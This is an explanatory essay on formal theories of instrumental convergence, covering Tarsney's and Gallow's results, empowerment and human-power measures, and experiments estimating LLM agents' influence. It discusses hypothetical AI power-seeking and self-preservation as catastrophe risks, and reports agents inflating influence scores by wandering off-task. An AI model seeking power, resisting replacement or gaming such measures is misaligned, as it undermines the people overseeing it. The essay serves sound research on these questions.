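Information works in a similar way. Suppose the robot can call ahead for free to find out whether the kitchen door has jammed. It can then go to the kitchen if the door works and to the pantry if not, which gives coffee with probability 0.9 and tea with probability 0.1. Without the call, no strategy produces that lottery. With utilities of 1 for coffee, 0.6 for tea and 0 for nothing, the call raises the robot's expected utility from 0.9 to 0.96. Robots that like tea best can ignore the answer and go to the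 pantry, so the call leaves their expected utility unchanged.

Tarsney relates this to Good's theorem (1966), which states that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximiser. An agent can always do what it would have done without the information, so free information never removes a lottery from its region.

A puzzle that Gallow calls "Pay for Ignorance" shows what this reasoning assumes. An agent wants only paperclips, and it will later be able to hand one over. A predictor that is never wrong has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand one over, and none otherwise. The agent will learn the prediction before it chooses, unless it gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant.

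Suppose the agent treats its own choice as evidence of the prediction. If it knows the prediction, handing over a paperclip only leaves it with one fewer, so it refuses. The predictor will have foreseen this, and the agent ends up with nothing. If it doesn't know the prediction, handing over a paperclip is good evidence that it has 100, so it hands one over. An agent that foresees all this will give up 90 paperclips to avoid free information, which leaves it with 9. It would do better, with 99, if it could learn the prediction and stick to a plan to hand over the paperclip regardless. Tarsney's argument therefore requires either an agent that can commit itself to ignoring what it learns, or a situation in which nobody is predicting its choices. Most everyday decisions meet the second condition well enough, but it is less likely to hold for software that other people can copy and test.

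Tarsney admits that the connection is looser for resources. Money, energy or computing power would increase an agent's power by interiority if they made it better at pursuing any goal, as the service key does. If a resource helps with many goals but not all, the larger region still touches the edge of the smaller one somewhere, so only inclusion applies and convergence is strict instead of absolute. Even inclusion fails if getting the resource closes off something the agent could have done before. Gallow mentions two ways that having more options can itself be a burden. A longer menu takes longer to think about, and other people may resent an agent that has more options than they do. In Tarsney's framework, such burdens change the outcomes, so the longer menu doesn't contain all the original lotteries.

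### Is it trivial that agents want power?

Gallow objects that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then more power is useful to you. But free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody infers that superintelligent machines will carry them around. What counts as power on this definition also depends on the agent's ends, so a forecaster who doesn't know those ends can't tell what power would look like for the agent, or whether it would come at humanity's expense. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about POWER, writing that it isn't surprising that agents would seek to be in a better position to achieve their goals.

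Tarsney accepts that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary. But his definitions, unlike the one Gallow criticises, do not refer to the agent's own ends. He also argues that if one position surrounds another by interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent will accept some risk of a bad outcome to move from the smaller region to the larger. If the larger region merely includes the smaller, an agent may accept some risk to get the larger one, but no agent would accept any risk to get the smaller one.

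The service key shows how large such risks can be. Suppose that a robot that tries to get the key and fails is certain to end up with its least favourite outcome. A robot with utilities of 1 for coffee, 0.6 for tea and 0 for nothing has an expected utility of 0.533 without the key and 0.633 with it, so it will try for the key if the probability of failure is below about 16 per cent. For other robots, the limit varies between 13 and 23 per cent, depending on how much they value their second choice. A forecaster who knows only that a robot has goals can therefore predict that it will accept a 13 per cent chance of its worst outcome to get the key.

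That is a real prediction, and it distinguishes the key from the birthday candles. Free candles open up few new possibilities, so most agents would take no risk to get them. But the prediction depends on the key shifting the odds in every direction by a known amount. To say the same of money or computing power, a forecaster would need evidence about the agent's situation that the theorems don't supply. Tarsney says real options will rarely, if ever, stand in a relation of inclusion or interiority. He compares his results to Good's theorem, which is informative even though real information is almost never free. The comparison seems fair for survival, where the trade-offs may be small, but less so for resources an agent has to work or compete for.

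In a reply to critics of their work on AI risk, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite both Gallow and Tarsney and write that the exact force of instrumental convergence arguments "remains under investigation". They suggest strengthening the arguments with assumptions about the agent's surroundings, since a desire for power or self-preservation is more likely to lead to catastrophe if people constantly replace AI systems with better models, take what they produce and frustrate most of their goals. In Tarsney's terms, such treatment would shrink the set of lotteries available to an agent that does not seek power, and so could make larger risks worth taking.

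## Why can no such definition rank every choice and still predict?

A broader definition than Tarsney's four could rank some of the pairs of choices they leave unranked, such as the pantry and the kitchen with the jammed door. But Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair and still be predictive.

His Proposition 5 applies to any ranking of decision trees, whether or not the ranking concerns power. No complete ranking can be weakly convergent overall and also strictly convergent wherever it ranks one position above another.

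Tarsney proves that no complete ranking satisfies weak convergence, the condition that makes a ranking predictive. This holds even for cyclic rankings, which place X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, because the proof assumes nothing that rules them out.

The result requires at least three outcomes. If a robot could end up only with tea or with nothing, it would want either the highest possible chance of tea or the lowest, and symmetry would make these two preferences equally likely. This determines what share of robots would choose each position, so a complete predictive ranking exists. With a third outcome, the choice also depends on how much a robot values its second-favorite outcome, which symmetry doesn't determine.

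### Remove or boost

Suppose an office has two vending machines and the robot can use only one. Each machine can deliver tea, coffee or nothing. The "remove" machine lets the robot rule out one of these outcomes, then picks between the other two with equal probability. The "boost" machine lets the robot raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others.

Whatever the robot wants, it will either strike out the outcome it likes least or boost the one it likes most. Its choices stay the same if we add a constant to all its utilities or multiply them all by a positive number, so we can set the utility of its best outcome to 1 and its worst to 0, and call the utility of the middle one m. The robot would be equally happy with the middle outcome for certain or with a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability m and the worst otherwise.

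The remove machine gives the best and middle outcomes a probability of 1/2 each, so it is worth (1 + m)/2. The boost machine gives the best outcome a probability of 3/5 and the middle one 1/5, so it is worth (3 + m)/5. The remove machine is worth more when 5(1 + m) > 2(3 + m), or m > 1/3.

The robot that values coffee at 1, tea at 0.6 and nothing at 0 gets 0.8 from the remove machine and 0.72 from the boost machine, so it uses remove. If it valued tea at only 0.1, it would get 0.55 from remove and 0.62 from boost, and would use boost.

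Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible, which here means m is near 1. Such a robot mainly wants to avoid one bad outcome. The remove machine rules that outcome out, while the boost machine still produces it one time in five. A "hard to please" agent finds most outcomes nearly as bad as possible, so m is near 0. It mainly wants one good outcome, which it has a 3/5 chance of getting with boost but only 1/2 with remove.

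Neither description favours any outcome in advance. Tea, coffee and nothing may each be the dreaded outcome for a third of easy-to-please robots and the favourite for a third of hard-to-please robots.

Tarsney's conditions don't let a forecaster rule out any region of utility functions, so one type can make up most of a population but not all of it. Suppose 99 per cent of robots value two outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, in random order, and the remaining 1 per cent have each utility drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. This mixture meets all the conditions, and at least 99 per cent of robots choose remove. If the 99 per cent instead value one outcome at 1 and two at 0, at least 99 per cent choose boost.

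A ranking that puts remove above boost is therefore wrong about the hard-to-please population, and one that puts boost above remove is wrong about the easy-to-please population. A tie is wrong about both, because it implies an even split. A predictive ranking must leave the two machines unranked, so it isn't complete. Tarsney's proof starts from the pure populations and uses the fact that permitted distributions can come as close to them as we like.

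His proof also covers any larger number of outcomes n. Remove leaves n − 1 equally likely outcomes, while boost gives one outcome a probability of 3/(n + 2) and each of the others 1/(n + 2). Remove is better exactly when the average utility of all outcomes except the worst is above 2/3. If there are ten outcomes, an agent that dreads only one gets an expected utility of 1 from remove and 11/12 from boost. An agent that wants only one gets 1/9 from remove and 1/4 from boost.

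Relabelling the outcomes doesn't help, because each machine treats all outcomes alike, so relabelling leaves it unchanged. In the triangle of lotteries, the regions the two machines can reach are smaller triangles that overlap to form a six-pointed star. The remove machine reaches the edges of the large triangle, where some outcome is impossible, and the boost machine gets closer to its corners. Neither region contains the other, so none of Tarsney's four relations ranks the two machines.

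Tarsney thinks this reflects a more general fact, that agents with differently shaped utility functions want kinds of power that are hard to compare. If an agent finds all but a few extreme outcomes about equally good, it will want control over those few. If its utilities fall into a good cluster and a bad cluster, it will mainly want to ensure an outcome from the good cluster, and won't care much which one.

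### Incomplete or non-predictive

Any definition of power that doesn't refer to how agents come by their goals is therefore either incomplete, because it leaves pairs like remove and boost unranked, or not predictive for some population of agents. A formula that gives each position a number ranks every pair, so the theorem applies to all such formulas.

Economists who measure freedom of choice face the same gap. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) calls it very compelling to compare menus by whether one contains the other, but observes that this often gives no answer, so it adds an index based on the number of options. That may be reasonable for a measure of freedom, which doesn't have to predict what people will choose. A forecaster has less room to fill gaps by convention. If a definition of power ranked remove above boost, and the agents turned out to be the hard-to-please mixture,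 fewer than 1 per cent of them would choose the supposedly more powerful option. An incomplete definition seems better for prediction, because the forecaster at least knows when to look for other evidence.

That evidence need not show what the agent wants. To predict the choice between remove and boost, a forecaster only has to know whether m is usually above or below 1/3, not whether the robot prefers tea or coffee. Knowing how robots of this kind respond to gambles between their favourite and least favourite outcomes would be enough.

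### How many choices go unranked?

A single pair is enough to prove the theorem, so the proof does not show how common such pairs are. Tarsney concludes only that instrumental convergence "might" have limited predictive value.

We can at least test individual pairs of positions. Take any three utilities and assign them to tea, coffee and nothing in all six possible ways. A symmetric distribution gives each assignment the same probability. A predictive ranking can therefore place one position at least as high as another only if, for every set of three utilities, the agent prefers that position in at least half of the six assignments, counting a tie as half. If the agent prefers it in fewer than half for even one set, a population made up almost entirely of agents with those utilities will mostly choose the other position. Turner and colleagues in effect define "most" the same way, by counting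 how many rearrangements of the rewards favor each option.

The kitchen with the jammed door passes this test against the pantry because it always wins at least three of the six assignments. Remove and boost fail it because all six assignments favour remove when m is above 1/3 and boost when m is below 1/3.

The test also gives a discouraging result for very simple choices. Suppose two vending machines have one button each:

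| Machine | Tea | Coffee | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Q | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

These two lotteries were a problem for permuted inclusion because two thirds of hard-to-please robots choose Q. Easy-to-please robots consider only the probability of their least preferred outcome. Coffee and getting nothing are both less likely under P than under Q, so two thirds of these robots choose P. Therefore, no predictive ranking can compare the two machines.

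The same happens with any two fixed lotteries that differ in the probability they give each of the three outcomes, because one lottery must give two outcomes a higher probability and the third a lower one. If the lotteries differ on only two outcomes, robots split evenly between them. So when there are three outcomes and neither option leaves the robot any further decisions, a predictive ranking can treat the options as tied or leave them unranked, but it can never rank one above the other.

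Gallow's proof that random agents split evenly in one-off choices must therefore assume more than symmetry between outcomes. Independent uniform utilities give an even split because they make a utility of 0.9 as likely as one of 0.1, so easy-to-please agents are as common as hard-to-please ones.

Real choices usually leave something further to decide, and then one position may offer enough extra options to win every vote. Tarsney expects the gaps to matter least when one option offers near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Finding out how often agents face choices that a predictive ranking can settle would take a survey of realistic decisions.

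### Is it reasonable to require success under every distribution?

Under Proposition 5, a predictive ranking must hold for every symmetric distribution, even contrived ones like the 99 per cent mixtures. A forecaster who could rule out some of these distributions could rank more pairs.

In the economics of freedom, a single definition can rank the same sets of options differently depending on which preferences one is willing to rule out. Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, starts from a collection of preference orderings that a person might turn out to have. One set of options offers more effective freedom than another if, for every ordering in the collection, it contains an option that beats everything in the other set. Foster shows that, depending on the collection, this method can rank sets by the value of their best option alone or by how many options they contain.

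Tarsney's standard is fair to apply to anyone who claims to predict power-seeking while knowing nothing about an agent's goals. Someone who knows nothing about those goals has no grounds for thinking that hard-to-please agents are rare. But few forecasters need to claim they know so little, and the most obvious alternative is to assume a single probability distribution over goals.

One natural assumption is that each outcome's utility is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Once we know the highest and lowest of the three draws, the remaining one is equally likely to lie anywhere between them. So m is uniform between 0 and 1 and exceeds 1/3 with probability 2/3, which means two thirds of robots choose remove. Tarsney notes that such an assumption lets us calculate the probability of any choice or sequence of choices.

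The difficulty is to justify that distribution over others that treat outcomes just as impartially. Suppose a forecaster draws m in some other way and then decides at random which outcome is best, which is in the middle and which is worst. (If the best and worst utilities also vary between 0 and 1, the distribution meets all of Tarsney's conditions.) The prediction changes considerably:

| How the forecaster draws m | Robots that choose remove |
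|---|---|
| Fourth root of a uniform number | 98.8% |
| Uniform number | 66.7% |
| Square of a uniform number | 42.3% |
| Tenth power of a uniform number | 10.4% |

Assuming a uniform distribution for other powers of m can give any percentage strictly between 0 and 100. Knowing nothing about m gives no reason to prefer one row over another. Someone who knows nothing about m also knows nothing about its square root, but most robots will choose remove if m is uniformly distributed and boost if its square root is.

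Even if everyone agreed to use independent uniform utilities, the prediction would vary with the number of outcomes. In Tarsney's general version of the choice, the probability of choosing remove is 2/3 with three outcomes, 1/2 with four and about 11 per cent with ten. As the number of outcomes grows, the average utility of all but the worst approaches 1/2, well below the 2/3 required to choose remove.

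Fixing a distribution therefore restores probabilities, but they are only as good as the reasons for choosing that distribution. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that what optimal policies tend to do "seems to depend on one's prior beliefs", but add that we have some prior information, since AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad argues that facts about most value functions can support a prediction about a particular agent only when combined with assumptions about its capacity to learn and its training environment. The remove and boost machines support this argument. A forecaster with good evidence about how a class of agents acquires its goals can predict the choice, but a prediction based on a distribution picked only for convenience mostly reflects that pick.

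### Knowing the distribution may still not give a scale of power

A forecaster who does have good evidence and knows the goal distribution can easily make a ranking that is both complete and predictive. For any two positions, the forecaster ranks the one that more of the agents would choose above the other. But this doesn't guarantee that power is a quantity that each position has more or less of.

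Suppose an agent chooses between three rooms that each lead to a single outcome, A, B or C, and is equally likely to rank the outcomes ABC, BCA or CAB, from best to worst. It prefers A to B under ABC and CAB, B to C under ABC and BCA, and C to A under BCA and CAB, so each of these preferences has probability 2/3. To predict these choices, a definition of power would have to give A's room more power than B's, B's more than C's, and C's more than A's, which is impossible.

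The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the same pattern among voters, known as Condorcet's paradox. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though every voter ranks the three options consistently. Each agent in the example also has consistent preferences. The cycle appears only when a forecaster who doesn't know which agent is in the corridor predicts which room in each pair the agent would probably choose.

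That goal distribution isn't symmetric, because it includes the order ABC but not BAC. One might hope that symmetry would remove the circle, and it does so for rooms with a single certain outcome, where every comparison becomes an even split. It doesn't do so in general. Add a third one-button machine, R, to the two described earlier:

| Machine | Tea | Coffee | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
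| Q | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| R | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If all robots are hard to please and each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, two thirds choose Q over P. Two thirds also choose R over Q, because R gives a higher chance of tea and of nothing. And two thirds choose P over R, because P gives a higher chance of tea and of coffee. Among easy-to-please robots, all three majorities reverse. Adding 1 per cent of other robots to either population, as Tarsney's conditions require, would barely change these figures. Yet the three machines offer the same probabilities under different labels, so a definition that ignores labels would give them equal power.

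In both examples, the agent's values for the three options are linked, because a robot that badly wants tea rates all three machines by their chance of tea. Circles can also arise when the values are independent. Suppose room X is always worth 0.6 to the robot. Room Y is worth 0.8 with probability 3/5 and 0 otherwise. Room Z is worth 1 with probability 2/5 and 0.2 otherwise. Then Y beats X 60 per cent of the time, Z beats Y 64 per cent of the time, and X beats Z 60 per cent of the time.

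*Intransitive Dice* (Morrison, 2013) traces this effect to a short 1959 note by Steinhaus and Trybuła. It later became well known through sets of dice in which each die tends to beat the next and the last tends to beat the first. *Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of ℤᵈ* (2026) constructs three independent scores with the same average that form such a cycle, each beating the next with a probability between 50.4 and 51.6 per cent. If the scores were the values of three positions, a measure of power based on average value would rate the positions equal and miss the cycle.

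None of this prevents prediction when the goal distribution is known. The forecaster can calculate what share of agents would choose each option without scoring the options for power. A power score could still be a useful shortcut if it were easier to calculate and usually agreed with those shares. But the forecaster would have to check that it did, because the two can disagree even when the distribution is fixed. In one of Turner and colleagues' small environments, the option with more POWER is the less likely choice.

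## Do numerical measures such as empowerment avoid the problem?

Tarsney's theorem implies that any numerical score of power that ignores how agents get their goals will give wrong predictions for some population of agents. Such a score could still be useful if those populations were rare, or if it predicted something other than agents' choices.

### Counting what an agent can reach

The best-known measure of this kind is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* (2005) as something almost any organism would do well to seek. A bacterium benefits from more sugar, a chimpanzee from higher status and a person from more money, partly because each then has more options.

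Suppose an observer knows how often an agent takes each action and has to guess which state it will end up in. Learning which action the agent took reduces the observer's uncertainty. Information theory measures the reduction in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. The size of the reduction depends on how often the agent takes each action, and empowerment is the largest reduction that any mix of actions can produce:

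Empowerment = max over p(a) of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here p(a) is the probability of action a. H(S) is the observer's uncertainty about the later state S, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action A. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the communication channel from actions to later states.

If every action has one certain result, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the result. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot in the repaired kitchen can end up with tea or coffee, so it has 1 bit, while a robot in the pantry has 0. In a maze where an agent can step in four directions or wait, there are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. On a wide open floor, these lead to only 61 squares, which gives 5.9 bits. From the closed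 end of a long, straight corridor, they lead to six squares, or 2.6 bits.

When chance plays no part and agents care only about the final outcome, this count also predicts choices. Suppose one room leads to any of three outcomes and another leads to a fourth. Under a symmetric goal distribution, and leaving ties aside, each outcome is equally likely to be the robot's favourite, so the robot chooses the first room with probability 3/4. If two rooms share some outcomes, those outcomes give it no reason to prefer either room, and it is still more likely to choose the room with more outcomes. The count therefore gives a complete ranking that predicts choices. This doesn't contradict Tarsney's theorem, because his remove and boost machines both leave the outcome partly to chance.

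Economists trying to measure freedom arrived at the same count. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) started from three conditions: all sets with only one option give equal freedom, two options give more freedom than either alone, and adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which gives more. They proved that the only ranking that meets all three conditions ranks sets by their number of options.

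Sen (1991), in *Welfare, Preference and Freedom*, replied that a measure of freedom can't ignore preferences, because three options a person considers terrible give that person less freedom than three excellent ones. This objection has less force against a forecaster with a symmetric goal distribution, who has no reason to think any outcome worse than another. But suppose the forecaster learns that almost no robot wants to return without a drink. Adding that option to a room would still raise the room's empowerment, but hardly any more robots would go there.

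### What chance does to the scores

Tarsney considers another measure: the highest probability the agent can give an event, averaged over all events. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "tea or coffee". With three outcomes there are eight events, including the one with no outcomes and the one with all three.

A third measure, expected best utility, is closely related to POWER. It is the highest expected utility an agent can get from a position, averaged over a goal distribution. The table uses independent uniform utilities between 0 and 1 for this measure.

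| Measure | Pantry | Kitchen with jammed door | Remove | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.585 | 0.214 |
| Event average | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.6875 | 0.65 |
| Expected best utility | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.6 |

All three measures correctly rank the kitchen above the pantry, a pair that Tarsney's four definitions leave unranked.

The remove machine also scores higher than the boost machine on these measures. If the robot uses each machine's three buttons equally often, all three outcomes are equally likely, so the observer starts with 1.585 bits of uncertainty. Learning which button was pressed reduces this to 1 bit for the remove machine and 1.371 bits for the boost machine. The remove machine has the higher event average because it can guarantee an outcome from any chosen pair, while the boost machine can raise the probability of getting one to only 4/5. This outweighs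 the boost machine's advantage for single outcomes, where it can give a chosen outcome a probability of 3/5 instead of 1/2.

Yet hard-to-please robots, each wanting only one outcome, all choose boost. Of the three measures, only expected best utility changes its ranking for this population, scoring boost 0.6 and remove 0.5. The other two scores don't depend on what the robots want.

The event average is an expected best utility, so it makes an assumption about goals even though it appears not to. The highest probability an agent can give an event is the best expected utility available to an agent that values everything in the event at 1 and everything else at 0. Averaging over all events is therefore the same as tossing a fair coin for each outcome to decide whether the agent values it at 1 or 0. With three outcomes, this makes easy-to-please and hard-to-please robots equally common, so the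 robots split evenly between the machines. The event average still ranks remove higher, because easy-to-please robots gain 0.2 by choosing remove, while hard-to-please ones gain only 0.1 by choosing boost.

With ten outcomes, the measures no longer agree. Empowerment is still higher for remove (0.152 bits against 0.133), but the event average is now higher for boost (0.583 against 0.555), and so is expected best utility (0.568 against 0.545). Most robots with independent uniform utilities then choose boost, so empowerment gives the wrong prediction even for a population that nobody designed as a counterexample.

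Expected best utility does better because it takes the goal distribution into account, but the forecaster still has to find that distribution. Economists studying the value of keeping options open met a similar difficulty. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later, and who never prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. Given one further consistency condition, the person behaves as if averaging the value of the best item over several possible future tastes. But an observer can't infer from the person's menu choices how likely each taste is, because doubling a taste's probability has the same effect on those choices as doubling the utilities that go with it.

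Even with the right distribution, an average can fail to predict choices, as in Turner and colleagues' small environment. The same can happen with the vending machines. If robots value their best outcome at 1, their worst at 0 and the middle one at the square of a uniform random number, both machines have an expected best utility of 2/3, but most robots choose boost.

### Measures that start from a list of goals

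*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure of how much power a person has, intended as an objective for AI systems. Computing it doesn't require knowing what the person wants. The system estimates the probability that the person would achieve each goal on a list if they tried. It raises each probability to a power ζ, adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. A person who can choose between k goals and be certain of success has log₂ k bits of power, just as with empowerment.

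Setting ζ above 1 rewards reliability. With ζ at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses that together cover four outcomes scores 0. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the power-and-logarithm form from axioms. Their inspiration was Sen's capability approach, which judges people's welfare by what they are able to do and be.

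The axioms don't determine which goals belong on the list, and that choice can reverse a ranking. For the vending machines with ζ = 2, if the only goals are to get tea, to get coffee and to get nothing, the total before taking the logarithm is 3 × (1/2)² = 0.75 for remove and 3 × (3/5)² = 1.08 for boost, so boost ranks higher. If we add three goals, each to avoid one of these outcomes, the totals become 3.75 for remove and 3 for boost, so remove ranks higher. The first list contains only the kind of goal that hard-to-please robots have, and the second adds the kind that easy-to-please robots have.

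Leaving goals out altogether causes a different problem, because the measure then counts useless options as well as useful ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. An assistant can offer either a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals, or controls that achieve whichever goal the person chooses. At each step, the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so the board allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The controls allow only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, because the person can achieve one of four goals at one of three steps or achieve none. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore offer the board, even though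 the person would want the controls whichever of the four goals they had.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig designed that example so that the measures would differ. To test ordinary cases, they also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, eight actions led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. They compared empowerment with a score that rises with the average chance of achieving a goal. That average is the expected best utility of hard-to-please agents. The rank correlation they report implies that the two scores rank about 79 per cent of pairs of states in the same order.

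The measures agreed less reliably on which state was best. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also calculated a third measure, how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happened. It picked the same best state out of 50 as empowerment in 57.8 per cent of environments, and the same one as the goal-based score in 41.8 per cent. The researchers point out that their test made agreement more likely, because it contained nothing like the useless switches.

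### Measuring AI agents

Early calculations of POWER used small grid worlds. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) describe a maze in which an agent with a short planning horizon had the most POWER at local junctions. They also added a second agent and averaged each agent's expected value over pairs of reward functions. Mapping POWER in this way shows which positions are useful on average, but it doesn't predict where a particular agent will go.

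Agents built on language models are harder to measure, because they act through text and the same state can be described in many ways. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, converted the text into lists of numbers and trained neural networks to estimate how strongly each action affected later states. They measured the influence agents had under their own policies, and this influence can be far below the maximum possible. In a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate this influence directly, their estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values.

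Song and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic web tasks, and found that agents with more influence tended to perform better. Influence had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward on three of the four kinds of site. It had no clear relationship with reward on the fourth, a shopping site, possibly because the hard part there was reasoning about prices. Across all four kinds of site together, the correlation was 0.39. Simpler measures, such as how many different states an agent visited, had weaker correlations, between −0.04 and 0.16.

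Some agents scored highly for influence that didn't help them, much like the person with the useless switches. In 40 per cent of its runs on a copy of Reddit, Qwen left for external websites, which raised its score even though it was failing its tasks. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands, and the variety of error messages raised their scores. Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect agents with more influence to perform better, but it assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed over the environment's states. A forecaster who uses it to predict performance still relies on a goal distribution.

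Their closest experiment to power-seeking used a shop's administration site from which they had removed the automatic login. To do its tasks, an agent first had to find a username and password on another page and enter them. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (Actual influence can't be negative, but the estimate can.)

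A monitoring system could use such jumps to notice when an agent gains access to something important, without needing a list of suspicious actions in advance. But the agents had to log in to do their work, so the experiment doesn't show that they prefer options with more empowerment. A test of that would give agents with varied goals a choice between two ways to finish a task, one of which brings more access than the task needs. Song and colleagues write that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

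A measure of power predicts behaviour much better when designers make it the agent's objective. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid world to increase the power of a simulated human stuck behind a locked door. They counted every open square as a possible goal for the human and did not tell the robot which one the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

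That robot valued the human's power for its own sake, but instrumental convergence is a claim about agents that value other things. Salge and colleagues note that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek a goal state where empowerment is low. Agents with other final goals often have to enter such states to achieve them.

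## How much depends on how outcomes are described?

Every calculation so far starts from a list of outcomes, such as tea, coffee and no drink. The forecaster writes the list, and a different list can change the prediction. When the kitchen door works, the pantry offers tea, the kitchen offers tea or coffee, and three quarters of all possible robots choose the kitchen. This calculation counts tea from the pantry and tea from the kitchen as the same outcome. If a robot might care which room its tea comes from, there are three outcomes, two of them in the kitchen. Under a symmetric goal distribution, each is equally likely to be the robot's favourite, so the kitchen's share falls to two thirds.

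Now suppose the pantry has four kinds of mug, the robot can take any of them, and the forecaster counts tea in each mug as a separate outcome. The pantry then leads to four outcomes and the kitchen to two, so only a third of robots choose the kitchen. The mugs may already have been there, in which case only the forecaster's description of the outcomes has changed.

The list of outcomes also affects how much power an agent can have. Tarsney grants that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is arguably impossible if one divides outcomes finely enough.

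### Desires about whole worlds

Gallow divides outcomes as finely as possible. In his model, an agent has desires about worlds, which are complete ways things could turn out, including all of history. He assigns each world a number for how well it would satisfy the agent's desires. The forecaster doesn't know these numbers, but assigns probabilities to them that meet three conditions. Every world has the same expected value, μ. A world is as likely to be worth at least μ + x as at most μ − x. The values of different worlds are independent.

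Gallow calls a decision "small world" if some world could result from either of two acts, and "grand world" if each world could result from only one. The first kitchen calculation was small world, and the version that distinguishes the two rooms' tea was grand world. Gallow thinks arguments about AI risk should use grand worlds, because what an agent does is part of what happens. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi may prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize people's resources, and a small-world description can rule out that preference from the start.

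How outcomes are described matters most for acts with uncertain results. Suppose a vending machine has a tea button, a coffee button and a surprise button that gives tea or coffee with equal probability. If robots care only about the drink, none of them will strictly prefer the surprise button to both others, because an even chance of tea or coffee can't be better than the better of the two. But a robot that also cares how it gets its drink may prefer the surprise button because it enjoys being surprised. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision, every available act is uniquely best for infinitely many possible sets of desires.

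### What random desires predict

Gallow's even split between any two one-off acts follows from a symmetry in the probabilities of desires. If every value in a set of desires is reflected about μ, a world worth μ + 3 becomes worth μ − 3. The reflected desires are just as probable as the originals, and they reverse every preference between acts. Desires that favour one act are therefore as probable as desires that favour the other.

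With three or more acts, even odds between each pair do not guarantee that every act is equally likely to be the best. Gallow shows this by also assuming that the values of all worlds follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve). An act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averages vary less than single values. The spread of that expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of those worlds. The square root is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for a 50/50 gamble and 0.5 for an act with four equally likely results. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best available act, and also more likely to be the worst.

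Agents with random desires are therefore somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In the grand-world version of the vending machine, the surprise button is best for 30.4 per cent of robots, and the tea and coffee buttons for 34.8 per cent each.

How much an act leaves to chance also depends on the list of outcomes. Suppose three buttons reliably give tea, coffee and soup, and each is best for a third of robots. Coffee and soup always come in the same kind of cup, but tea comes in one of four kinds of mug at random. If the forecaster counts each kind of mug as a separate outcome, the tea button is best for 28 per cent of robots instead of a third.

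Gallow doubts that this bias favours the goals on Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement seems to leave more to chance, because an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent. A plan to eliminate humanity may depend on how people respond, which would also be hard to predict.

His last result about one-off choices is that in a grand-world decision with n acts, the agent chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The act beats any single rival with probability 1/2, and beating one makes it more likely to beat the others, because a win suggests that the agent values the act highly. The minimum is 25 per cent for three acts, 12.5 per cent for four and about 0.2 per cent for ten. It applies to every available act, however dangerous or pointless, so a forecaster can't rule anything out. But it is never higher than 1/n, so it doesn't establish that any act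 is convergent, even in Gallow's weak sense.

### Choices that lead to more choices

Gallow does find a bias towards keeping options open when one choice leads to another. Suppose someone offers a robot a different prize on each of five days. The robot can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If it waits four times, it gets the fifth prize. Each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, so the robot waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

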